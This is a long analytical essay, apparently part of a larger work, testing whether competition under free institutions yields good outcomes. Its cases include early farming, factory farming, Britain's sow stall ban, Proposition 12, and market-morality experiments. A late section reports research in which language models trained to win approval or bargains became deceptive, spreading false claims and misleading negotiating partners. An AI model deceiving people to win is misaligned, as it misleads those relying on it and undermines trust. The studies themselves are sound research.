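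Farming spread partly because settled people had more children. They didn't have to carry small children from camp to camp, so each child was easier to raise. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory in which early farming populations grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, a village of 100 people would have more than 14,000 descendants after five centuries.

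Farming also feeds more people from the same land. Suppose a valley can support 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. The farmers may be shorter and more tired, but they have ten times as many people to hold the valley or take the next one. Bowles adds that stored grain and livestock attract raiders, which may have led farmers to acquire weapons that they could also use against their neighbours. Nearby foragers had to move away, die or take up farming.

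At first, groups could go back to foraging, and some did. That became much harder as populations grew, because wild food could no longer feed everyone. Each family then had good reason to keep farming, even if everyone would have been better off as part of a smaller foraging population.

Crowding and a poorer diet eventually raised the death rate enough to stop population growth. According to Guzman and Weisdorf (2015), by the time fertility had returned to its original level, farmers were more numerous than their foraging ancestors, but they were worse nourished and worked longer hours.

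The Agta, hunter-gatherers in the northern Philippines who increasingly do farm work, provide some modern evidence for this mechanism. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, found that settling down increased disease and death, but that settling and farming together raised fertility enough to outweigh this, so mothers who made the change had greater reproductive success. *Demography of Grandmothering* puts fertility at 7.7 children per woman among settled mothers and 6.6 among mobile ones. A way of life can therefore spread even though more of the children born into it die. The link between farming and fertility varies between societies, so the Agta can't represent all early farmers.

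Assadi also points to the Andamanese, islanders in the Indian Ocean who kept foraging while farmers could not reach them by sea. He treats their isolation as a strong defensive advantage. He thinks such an advantage could prevent an evolutionary future, as could a world government or strong coordination between states. The example is suggestive but rather weak, because isolation kept out seeds and knowledge of farming as well as rivals.

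### Were the first farmers worse off?

Bowles estimated how much food an hour of work produced, using records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools. He counted the time spent grinding and husking grain, the grain lost in storage and the seed kept for planting. Farming yielded 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging 1,662. To produce 6,000 kilocalories, enough for perhaps three people, a farmer would have needed about 5.8 hours and a forager about 3.6. Allowing for the risk of bad harvests and the delay before a crop is ready lowered the hourly yields to 951 for farming and 1,628 for foraging.

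Modern data are an imperfect guide to people who lived 12,000 years ago, but most of the biases Bowles identifies make farming look more productive relative to foraging. His farmers had some metal tools and much better crops than the first farmers did, while recent foragers live on poorer land than their predecessors. He raised the farming figures by about 8 per cent because early farmers probably had more land to choose from. The foraging average is uncertain because it comes from few cases that differ widely. Food per hour is also not a full measure of welfare, since a steadier food store or a permanent house could have been worth some extra work.

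Skeletons give more direct evidence about health. Children who are hungry or often ill tend to grow into shorter adults, but height also depends on genes, and farmers who moved into Europe may have been genetically shorter than the foragers they met. To account for this, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, predicted the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their DNA and compared them with the heights implied by their long bones. They then repeated the analysis while also adjusting for ancestry, because the DNA prediction captures only some of the inherited differences in height.

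| Early farmers compared with | Using the genetic height score | Also adjusting for ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier foragers | 3.82 cm shorter than expected (p = 0.04) | 2.82 cm shorter (p = 0.12) |
| Later Europeans | 2.21 cm shorter than expected (p = 0.07) | 0.38 cm shorter (p = 0.74) |

The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if no real difference existed. The first result is fairly good evidence that farming stunted growth, but the evidence is weaker after the second adjustment. Marciniak and colleagues think that adjustment partly counts the same genes twice, so the true difference may lie between the two results. They had only 23 skeletons from before farming. They also cite an analysis by Cox and colleagues of more than 1,000 skeletons, which found that Europe's last foragers and first farmers had similar average heights.

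Evidence from elsewhere points mostly the same way. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents, although in some regions height stayed the same or rose. A difference of a few centimetres in height is some evidence about childhood food and illness, but little evidence about friendship, fear or how much people enjoyed their lives.

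The best evidence on working time again comes from the Agta. In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) recorded what 359 people in ten camps were doing at four points each day. In some camps all the work outside camp was foraging, while in others up to 80 per cent was something else, mostly farm labour. People in the camps that foraged less worked more and had less leisure. The University of Cambridge estimates that those who mainly farmed did about 30 hours of such work a week, compared with 20 for foragers. The change mostly affected women, who had half as much leisure in the camps most involved in farming as in the camps that only foraged.

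The comparison is better than most because everyone belongs to one population, but it isn't an experiment. Camps differed partly in how close they were to farms and how interested people were in the work. If some Agta chose longer hours because they wanted the rice or the money, then on a preference view they may be better off. The Agta also trade fish and meat for rice, which gives them two and a half to three and a half times the calories they give up. The first farmers' neighbours may not have had such favourable terms. On the other hand, modern rice fields produce much more than early plots did.

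The 20 hours exclude domestic chores, which took the average Agta adult about another 20, so foragers were not idle. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, used a broader definition of work, including childcare, in eight small-scale societies with varied ways of life. They estimated that, among people who did no commercial work, men worked about 45 hours a week and women about 53. The Efe of central Africa, the nearest to full-time foragers in the sample, worked the second least, but hours varied a lot between societies.

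The evidence makes it likely that many early farmers ate worse and worked harder than foragers, though the loss probably wasn't universal and its size is uncertain.

### More people with worse lives

Whether this made the world worse depends partly on how we count people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the valley's 100 foragers each have a welfare of 10, while its 1,000 farmers each have a welfare of 6. Average welfare has fallen, but the total has risen from 1,000 to 6,000. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare could welcome farming, provided the farmers' lives were worth living, while someone who cares about the average would regret it. People who give priority to preventing suffering would look mainly at the hunger, disease and dead children, all of which increased in number or amount in a crowded valley.

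On another view, what matters is who was harmed. The foragers who lost their land clearly were. It is harder to say that the farmers' distant descendants were harmed, because most of them would never have existed if their ancestors had kept foraging. So farming is a clear case of competition lowering the quality of life, but only some moral views imply that the outcome was worse overall.

### Villages and early states

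A historical case can test the sufficiency claim only if nobody held total control. For several thousand years after people began planting crops, farmers lived in villages that no state ruled. The first states arose in Mesopotamia and Egypt a little over 5,000 years ago, and nearly all of Europe's early farmers lived outside any state. The height evidence from Europe therefore comes from a period that met both of the claim's conditions, competition and the absence of totalitarianism.

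The misery of later farming societies is weaker evidence against the claim. Many early states were despotic, and their rulers took grain, forced people to work and kept slaves. Most were not strictly totalitarian, since their rulers had little control over daily life in distant villages, but a defender of the claim can reasonably blame those rulers for the suffering they caused. Farming helped make such rulers possible, because stored grain is easy to tax and a farmer can't easily leave his field. This suggests that the second condition is hard to keep, but doesn't show that keeping it would not be enough.

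A defender of markets can also reply that no courts or property law restrained competition among early farmers. This is a fair defence of Hayek and of Goldstein and Salib, but not of anyone who expects competition to produce good results without such law.

### The later gains

Farming also made modern life possible. Foragers lived in groups too small, and stored too little food, to support universities, hospitals or factories. If farming was a necessary step towards antibiotics, mass literacy and elected government, perhaps competition did lead to a good outcome, but only after a long time.

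In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and described a gradual recovery from impaired growth over 6,000 years, or about 240 generations. Better living conditions may not explain all of this recovery. Marciniak and colleagues also found that height rose after the early farming period, but most of the rise disappeared when they adjusted for ancestry, and they note that migrants from the steppe may have brought genes for tallness. The large gains in life expectancy and income came mostly after 1800, in the last 2 per cent of the time since farming began.

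Competition helped produce those gains. Firms made cheaper cloth and steel to win customers, and rival states paid for science because they feared one another. But people had competed for thousands of years without such results, so competition alone can't explain them. Luck probably helped too. For example, coal happened to lie where early industry could use it. Deliberate reform mattered a great deal, especially for health. Cities built sewers, governments paid for vaccination, and countries on both sides of the Cold War worked together to eradicate smallpox. Couples also began having fewer children, so extra output made people richer, whereas when farming spread it had just made them more numerous.

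Reform and competition are hard to separate. The economist Robin Hanson observes in *Will Design Escape Selection?* that many people now think of law and government as things good people design together, while his own work relies mostly on competition and selection. Public health may have spread partly because healthy workers and soldiers made a country stronger. If so, some reforms that look like free choices lasted because they also gave countries a competitive advantage, and they could disappear if that advantage ended.

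Assadi accepts that choice has more influence now than in the past, since countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. But he thinks this freedom may be temporary. Technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage, and that could end if progress slows. Income per person must also stop rising eventually if fixed resources can yield only so much wealth. Population growth could then push incomes back towards subsistence, perhaps much faster if minds can be copied. Falling birth rates make this seem remote now, but over many generations, groups that keep having large families will make up a growing share of the population unless enough of their children choose to live differently.

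## Industrial animal farming in liberal democracies

Industrial animal farming is a very large wrong on many moral views, and it thrives in countries with competitive markets, elected governments and independent judges. This makes it harder for a defender of liberal institutions to dismiss as evidence than the hardships of the first farmers, who lived without courts or elections.

### How many animals

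Slaughterhouses killed about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. That was about 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. Most were chickens. Ducks, at 4.2 billion, outnumbered pigs, sheep and cows combined. The UN agency records fish only by weight, so estimates of their number vary widely. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* cites one estimate of 29 to 149 billion farmed fish in 2019, with a midpoint of 77 billion, and another estimate of 124 billion.

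These totals don't measure how well the animals lived. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) uses an official US definition of factory farms, which covers large operations that confine animals for at least 45 days a year. By that standard, 99 per cent of livestock in the United States, or just over 10 billion animals, lived on factory farms in 2022. The definition does not depend on how much space each animal has, and it includes cattle that may have spent most of the year on pasture. It is a better guide to the lives of pigs and chickens. The Sentience Institute, which produced the estimate, puts the share at 98.6 per cent for pigs and over 99.9 per cent for chickens raised for meat.

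Worldwide figures are much less certain. Anthis and Reese Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any one time, are factory farmed, but they warn that they relied on a source whose methods are unclear.

Not all of this farming happens in liberal democracies. China slaughters the most land animals, nearly twice as many as the second-ranked United States. But the American figures alone are enough to make the case against the sufficiency claim, because that case doesn't depend on democracies treating animals worse than other states do.

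### Beings without money or votes

Carlsmith points out that markets weight demands by the resources behind them. A caged hen may badly want to spread her wings, but she can't pay for the space, so her wish affects the price of eggs only if some human buyer cares about it. In the welfare theorems, she is a good rather than a trader, so an economy can be perfectly efficient while every hen in it is miserable. Redistribution, which Goldstein and Salib rely on to help poor people, doesn't help her because she can't spend money.

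Some shoppers pay extra for better treatment of animals. But a shopper who wants fewer hens in cages bears the whole cost of her choice, barely changes the number of caged hens, and gets just as much of what she wants when other people pay. Her spending may therefore understate how much she cares. Some experiments suggest that markets themselves also weaken moral concern.

Politicians answer to voters, and animals have no say in choosing leaders. They also cannot threaten a revolt, as the poor do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, so they depend entirely on how much voters care about them compared with everything else voters want. The main American animal protection statute, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes animals raised for food.

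Producers also have a much more direct stake in the rules than most voters do. Sentient, a news outlet that covers animal farming, reports that the National Pork Producers Council spent $260,000 in the first quarter of 2026 lobbying on farm animal law and other issues. Charities lobby for the animals, but they have to raise the money from people who gain nothing from the lobbying themselves.

### Britain's ban on sow stalls

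Even when a government restrains its own farmers, foreign competition can undo some of the benefit. *Pig welfare* describes how farmers kept sows throughout pregnancy either tethered on a short chain or in sow stalls, which are pens too narrow for a pig to turn around in. Britain legislated against both practices in 1991 and gave farmers eight years to change. According to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, the government expected compliance to cost the industry about £9 million in total, because many farmers would have had to replace their equipment anyway.

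Britain's ban on sow stalls, in force from 1999, did not cover imported meat, so a Danish farmer could still keep sows in stalls and sell the bacon in London. In July 1998 an MP asked whether all pork and bacon sold in the country would have to meet British standards, and the minister replied that European single market rules did not allow it (Hansard 1998). He gave a similar answer in January 2000, citing the Treaty of Rome (Hansard 2000).

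British producers had expected supermarkets to protect them. According to Pig World, a trade magazine, one producer recalled investing in new buildings after retailers promised to require stall-free pork. Then the pound rose, Europe had a glut of pig meat, and the retailers bought cheaper Dutch, Danish and German pork. A supermarket that kept its promise would have paid more than its rivals for meat that looked the same on the shelf. BPEX (2011), an industry body, found that imports had risen steadily since 2002 and that the major retailers accounted for about 75 per cent of sales of imported pig meat.

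Faunalytics' *The English Pig Industry, First Report Of Session 2008-09*, a summary of a parliamentary inquiry, reports that the British pig herd shrank by 40 per cent between 1997 and 2007. Consumption of bacon and ham nevertheless held roughly steady, and consumption of other pig meat rose from 700,000 to 900,000 tonnes a year after 2001. Danish and Dutch farmers met the extra demand.

Sources disagree about how much of the decline the ban caused. Pig Progress' *UK to insist on EU pig welfare equality* (2009) reports the inquiry's conclusion that acting so far ahead of the rest of the EU had put British farmers at a "serious disadvantage" and helped drive many out of business. In The Poultry Site's *Did UK Implement Higher Animal Welfare Too Soon?* (2012), Peter Stevenson of the campaign group Compassion in World Farming replies that the ban added only 2 pence to the cost of producing a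 kilo of pig meat. He puts more blame on the strong pound and on the BSE crisis, which led Britain to ban cheap feed made from meat and bone before its neighbours did. Pork prices also fell so far worldwide in 1998 that even the most efficient British farms lost money.

Both accounts could be partly right, because a farmer already losing money on every pig may not be able to afford another 2 pence a kilo. But the 40 per cent figure starts in 1997, before the ban took effect, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole fall to animal welfare law.

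Competition did not cancel out the reform either. In the worst case, the ban caused the entire fall in British sow numbers, every British sow had previously lived in a stall, and a confined sow abroad replaced each one lost. Even then, of every 100 British sows, confined foreign sows would have replaced 40, and the other 60 would have got out of their stalls. The ban would still have achieved more than half of its purpose, though at a high cost to British farmers.

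A partial EU ban on sow stalls later closed some of the gap. It came into force on 1 January 2013, and the UK government (2012) announced that 18 member states would comply fully by then. Britain has since left the EU and looked for trade elsewhere. Of the 88 countries that have or are negotiating tariff-free access to its market for animal products, 84 have lower welfare standards than Britain, according to Faunalytics' *Why The U.K. Should Apply Its Animal Protection Standards To Imports*. Most of Britain's current and likely trading partners still allow sow stalls, at least in part.

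### Proposition 12

California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, bans the sale in the state of animal products from farms that don't meet its housing standards, wherever those farms are, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026). Pacific Research Institute's *Farm Bill looks to save California, and everyone else, from Prop 12*, which is critical of the measure, lists its main requirements: cage-free housing for laying hens, at least 43 square feet per veal calf and at least 24 square feet (about 2.2 square metres) per pig. The pig rule is aimed at breeding sows. The measure took full effect in January 2024.

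About 63 per cent of voters supported it, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. Many of them had presumably been buying ordinary pork and eggs, which fits the idea that people will back a standard that binds everyone even when they don't pay for it on their own.

Pork producers sued, arguing that California was in effect regulating farms in other states and that the Constitution did not allow it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the law. California held its own farmers and those in other states to the same standard, so it was not protecting local business from outside competition. The industry then turned to Congress, which has power over trade between states and can override such a law.

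In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill by 224 votes to 200. Amundson and Block (2026) of the Humane World Action Fund report that it included the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from imposing such standards on producers in other states. In September the Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own version, without the act, by 12 votes to 11. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa welcomed the vote but insisted that the final bill deal with Proposition 12, according to KIOW's *Ernst Welcomes Farm Bill Progress, More Work Needed* (2026). The bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0* (Wyant, 2026) still listed livestock rules among the disputes holding up the bill on 4 December, so Proposition 12 remained in force then.

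The law's opponents also make a democratic argument. The Office of Rep. Nunn's *Save Our Bacon* (2025) objects that California is telling the whole country how to farm, even though Iowans had no vote on the measure. Nunn's office also claims that pork prices have risen by more than 40 per cent since the law took effect, but this doesn't show how much of the increase the law caused. The American Veterinary Medical Association calls the requirements "not scientifically based" and thinks they limit vets' freedom to decide what suits particular animals. If the association is right, the law does less for pigs than its supporters believe.

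Proposition 12 changed what competition rewards. In *'If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market'*, Moynihan (2026) interviews Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who gets about 5 per cent more for the hogs he sells in California than elsewhere. He is afraid that Congress will take that market away. One farmer's prices can't show what happened to the industry, but British farmers were in the opposite position after 1999, when they paid for better housing and then had to compete with farmers who hadn't.

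The correction is also narrow. The housing standards cover laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, but not chickens raised for meat, which are by far the most numerous farmed land animals. The standards last only as long as enough voters want them and a higher level of government allows them.

### Was the end of slavery a fluke?

Defenders of open societies can reply that moral progress takes time, and their best example is the abolition of slavery. Enslaved people in the British Empire had no votes and almost no purchasing power, but campaigners in Britain published pamphlets, petitioned Parliament and boycotted sugar. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. This looks like the error correction that Goldstein and Salib count among democracy's strengths.

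MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that slavery could quite easily not have been abolished. It had been common in agricultural civilisations for thousands of years, and the British slave trade was still profitable when Parliament ended it, so he doubts that economic development would have ended slavery anyway. He gives much of the credit for abolition to a campaign that began among a small number of Quakers. Some historians give more weight to economic changes, including the decline of Caribbean plantations and the spread of wage labour.

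Nearly every country eventually abolished slavery, but not independently, since Britain pressed many of them to act with treaties and sometimes with warships. If one unlikely success led to most of the others, the number of abolitions is weak evidence of how often open societies correct a wrong of this size.

Abolition is also weaker evidence for elections than for free speech and the freedom to organise. Few people in Britain could vote in 1807, when Parliament banned the slave trade. The United States let a much larger share of its white men vote, but kept slavery until a civil war ended it. Enslaved people also fought for themselves, most successfully in Haiti, and some who escaped or bought their freedom wrote books that changed readers' minds. Farm animals can do neither, so even if abolition was likely, we can't assume a similar outcome for them.

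### What the case depends on

Anyone who denies that animals' suffering matters much can reject this case entirely. Some philosophers think that morality is a kind of agreement among those able to keep one, and others think that only rational beings count in their own right. But giving animals' suffering slightly less weight than people's is not enough to reject the case. If a farmed animal's suffering mattered a thousandth as much as similar suffering in a person, the harm to the 23 billion land animals on factory farms, an uncertain estimate, would still be equivalent to keeping 23 million people in such conditions all the time, before counting any fish. To avoid this conclusion, someone would have to set the weight much nearer to zero or doubt that the animals suffer badly.

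Someone who wants to maximise total welfare might defend animal farming by arguing that most farmed animals would otherwise never have existed. This argument supports breeding only animals whose lives are worth living. It is hard to believe that a sow who spends her pregnancies unable to turn around has such a life, and if she doesn't, the same reasoning implies that it would have been better not to breed her.

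Industrial animal farming in democracies is also only weak evidence against the policy reading of the sufficiency claim, which says only that competition without tyranny is the best available option. China's figures are no evidence that authoritarian governments treat animals better, and reformers could give animals legal guardians within a democracy.

Finally, factory farming is a present problem, while the sufficiency claim is about the long run. If a company learns to grow meat from cells for less than it costs to raise a chicken, competition could close the factory farms without anyone changing their mind about animals. So far, the number of farmed animals is still rising. Faunalytics finds that people are eating more chicken per person and that fish farms overtook wild fisheries by volume in 2013, although the yearly percentage growth in land animal slaughter has tended to fall. New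 technology also helped create the problem, since vitamin supplements and antibiotics made it practical to keep huge flocks indoors. Cheap substitutes might well end factory farming, but animals would still have no protection if costs later shifted back, and neither would other beings without money or votes.

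## Experiments on competition and moral behaviour

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, the economist Andrei Shleifer (2004) argues that people often blame greed for practices that competition spreads. His examples are child labour, bribery, very high executive pay, misleading company accounts and the commercial ventures of universities. Similarly, British supermarket managers need not have become greedier when they chose cheaper imports over stall-free pork.

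Shleifer assumes that business owners want to behave well but do so less when their income falls, just as people buy less of most things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every shoemaker employs only adults, makes a pair of shoes for £10 and sells it for £12. One of them starts employing children, which cuts his costs to £8 a pair, and he lowers his price to £10. An owner who still employs only adults has to match that price and earns nothing, so she can no longer afford to act on her values, even though they haven't changed.

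The argument applies only to practices that cut costs or raise revenue. If an importer bribes a customs officer to charge a lower tariff, he can undercut his competitors until they do the same, and neither he nor the officer has any reason to tell the police. A bribe for a permit that a firm was already entitled to raises the firm's costs, so it has a reason to complain. But competition can spread this kind of bribery too, where senior officials sell government jobs. The highest bidders are those who expect to collect the most in bribes, and honest candidates can't afford the posts.

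Shleifer doubts that the usual remedies can do much. Shoppers may one day pay more for shoes made without child labour, but a subcontractor who refuses to hire children could go bankrupt before then. Campaigns work best on companies with money to spare, such as Nike, whose brand lets it charge more. Governments can ban a practice, but bans often fail where the state is weak. He also warns that a practice people condemn isn't always harmful on balance, since a poor family's alternative to child labour may be hunger.

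Shleifer still expects competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer. Richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and as taxpayers who fund enforcement. He adds, citing the economist Benjamin Friedman, that moral views tend to become less tribal as incomes rise. Child labour fits this argument well, since rich countries ban it, but the slaughter of farm animals has so far kept rising as the world has grown richer. Shleifer's optimism also depends on continued growth, because competition without growth would leave only the pressure to cut costs.

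Other economists doubt that competition weakens ethics, even in the short run. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) examines the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will". In its theoretical model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences, but it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. That exception could matter a lot, because moral reform often starts with unusually scrupulous people, as the campaign against slavery did.

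### The mouse experiment

The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Morals and Markets*, a 2013 paper in *Science* by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. They offered participants money to let a mouse be killed. The mice were healthy, but a laboratory had no further use for them and would have killed them anyway. Falk and Szech bought and cared for the mice that participants chose to save.

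According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, participants saw a picture of a mouse and a video of how it would die. In one group, 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 or save the mouse, and 46 per cent took the money. Another 72 people bargained in pairs. If a pair agreed on how to split €20, they received the money and the seller's mouse died. In this group, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. The remaining participants traded in a larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list market framing and morality* (2013). There the share rose to 76 per cent and the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013).

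Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They found only small differences between deciding alone and trading when the goods were morally neutral, so the market seemed to affect moral restraint in particular. A news release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), compares their participants to shoppers who object to child labour or cruel meat production but still look for the cheapest product.

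The fall in price is weaker evidence. With nine sellers and seven buyers, at least two sellers go without a deal in every round, so they undercut one another, as they would if they were selling a morally neutral good such as umbrellas. Many people also refused the money. *Markets Tempt*, a personal web page, quotes Falk and Szech's finding that 22.2 per cent of those who bargained in pairs and 24.1 per cent of those in the larger market never traded. In another version of the individual choice, 27.1 per cent refused even €50.

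### Markets or repetition?

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, point out that people who decided alone made one decision, while those in the market played ten rounds. Falk and Szech also classified each seller by the lowest price she would accept in any round. This makes a big difference if people waver, because someone with a one in ten chance of giving in each round has a 65 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds.

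To separate the two explanations, Bartling and colleagues ran the experiment with and without a market, each for one round and for ten. Students in Zurich chose between extra money for themselves and a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India. In the market versions, two people bargained over how to split 20 francs, and if they agreed, the charity got nothing. In the other versions, one person decided which splits to accept and a passive partner received the rest. Most people saw the choice as a moral one. In a separate group of 62, all but one expected others to call taking the money inappropriate.

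| Share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less | No market | Market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

Comparing one round without a market to ten rounds with a market gives almost the same gap that Falk and Szech found. But when the number of rounds is the same, the gap shrinks to about five percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). It disappears when each person's typical price is used instead of their lowest.

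Repeating the decision made people more willing to take the money, but this effect came entirely from those who changed their price between rounds. Of the 98 people who decided ten times without a market, 41 never changed their price, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who decided once. Of the other 57, nearly 90 per cent accepted 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42 per cent did so in every round. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that doing the right thing in one round made people feel free to take the money in another.

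Repetition is a normal part of markets, but competition doesn't cause it, since people would buy eggs every week in a planned economy too. A more serious limitation is that Bartling and colleagues tested only pairs. None of their sellers had a rival who might undercut them, and Shleifer's argument is about pressure from rivals. Bartling and colleagues say they haven't shown markets to be harmless.

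### Forty-five experiments on one question

A single experiment depends on many design choices, such as whether participants' decisions affect a mouse or a leprosy patient. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured how much those choices affect the result. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with a competing group and a control group. Of the 95 teams that submitted a design, the researchers picked 50 at random, and 45 of those delivered working software. The researchers then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments, about 400 to each.

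The designs varied widely. In one experiment, participants solved puzzles, reported their own scores and earned 10 pence per correct answer. In the competitive version, they got another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. The team measured how much people exaggerated. In another, the fastest of 25 people at a dull task won £10, and afterwards everyone decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third team awarded symbolic medals, then let people spend a little to increase or reduce what others in their group received.

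On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was about −0.09 in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a random competitor would behave worse than a random member of the control group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference.

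The true effects differed between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. In the teams' planned analyses, eight experiments gave at least suggestive evidence of harm and two of benefit, while 35 showed no clear effect.

This spread matters as much as the average, because most researchers run one design and draw a general conclusion from it. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single experiment picked from their set would give a result between −0.48 and +0.31 in 95 per cent of cases. A team could therefore correctly find that competition does moderate harm, or moderate good, in its own experiment. Even an unlimited number of participants would only narrow the range to between −0.42 and +0.25. Falk and Szech's result and the challenge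 to it both come from one or a few closely related designs, so neither can settle the general question.

Huber and colleagues could not explain most of the variation in results between designs. Experts' ratings of the designs did not predict the results, although the better-rated half, analysed alone, gave no clear evidence of harm. Shleifer's argument implies that competition should do more damage when bad behaviour helps people win, as it did in 26 of the 45 designs. The damage was not clearly greater in those designs, but 45 may be too few to detect a difference. The participants were strangers competing online for small sums, and none risked losing a business.

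### Language models that compete for an audience

Researchers can study stronger competitive pressure in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because training can shift a model's behaviour towards whatever wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to compete for approval in sales, elections and social media.

In the sales task, the model received a product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches for the product. Another language model then played 20 customers with different life stories, who each commented on the pitches and picked one. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election and social media tasks worked the same way, with candidates' biographies and news articles in place of product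 descriptions. El and Zou told the models to stick to the truth.

They then compared each trained model with its original version on new material, and used another language model to check for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for training that included comments. The gain is the trained model's share of wins minus the 50 per cent that two equal models would each get.

| Task and model | Gain in percentage points | False content before training | False content after training |
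|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also found increases in populist rhetoric in the election messages and in encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media. In one small but typical fabrication, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news article had reported at least 78.

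El and Zou report a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, from about two false posts in a hundred to about five. Their abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. The link between winning and lying is looser than they suggest in the abstract. Llama got better at winning over social media users while posting fewer falsehoods. Qwen made more false claims about products but its sales barely rose, so training itself may have made the model less careful, whatever it was rewarded for. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help to test this.

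The gains carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. People shown two product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). The rise in harm partly depended on how the audience was simulated. When El and Zou gave the simulated audience only demographic details such as age and income instead of life stories, false sales claims and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real customers might also punish false claims once the product arrives, which the simulated customers could not do.

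### Later studies of competing models

No exact replication of El and Zou's experiment seems to have appeared in 2026, but several studies of similar situations did, and their results conflict on whether dishonesty is an advantage.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) supports El and Zou. It finds that models trained only to get good deals became deceptive without being rewarded for it, and that deception increased with bargaining skill. Their language stayed bland while they made offers that the other side should have walked away from. When two trained negotiators faced each other, they destroyed some of the value they could have shared. The paper proposes changing the training and having an outside party impose rules on honesty, so somebody again has to police the competition.

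In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models bid against one another for work. They deceived by default, and more when explicitly told they could, but the extra deception didn't help them win. Some of the strongest models won 80 per cent of their longer contests when the instructions didn't mention deception but only 66 per cent when deception was explicitly allowed, so a moderate amount of lying seems to have worked better than a lot.

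*MemeEconomy* (2026) reports the opposite of El and Zou's result. Ten models competed for approval points in a simulated online forum, and those that made the fewest harmful choices scored highest. Nine of the ten would have scored higher if each of their harmful choices had earned as much as their average harmless one. But the models with middling ethics didn't learn from the penalties and kept making harmful choices that lost them points. This counts against the idea that harmful conduct always brings a competitive advantage, and also against the hope that agents will stop whenever it doesn't.

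*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied twelve language models that traded and exchanged emails over a long period. The models misled each other more when their stock ran low or when they had just received a misleading email. More capable models were no more likely to mislead others or to be targeted. The models misled each other less as time went on, so short experiments might overstate dishonesty in lasting markets, at least where traders meet again.

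### From conduct to selection

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether competition changes how people behave, usually within an hour or two. They don't measure whether it changes which people remain as competitors, since a participant who gives up €10 to spare a mouse is just as likely as anyone else to take part in the next study.

In a real market, though, competitive selection can make conduct worse on average even if it never corrupts anyone. Suppose that ruthless firms produce 1 per cent of an industry's output and grow 1 per cent a year faster than the rest, and that no firm ever changes its conduct. After about 460 years, ruthless firms will produce half of the output, yet an experiment in any of those years would find that competition had no effect on anybody's morals. If customers reward honesty, honest firms could grow faster instead, so the arithmetic doesn't tell us which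 way selection will go.

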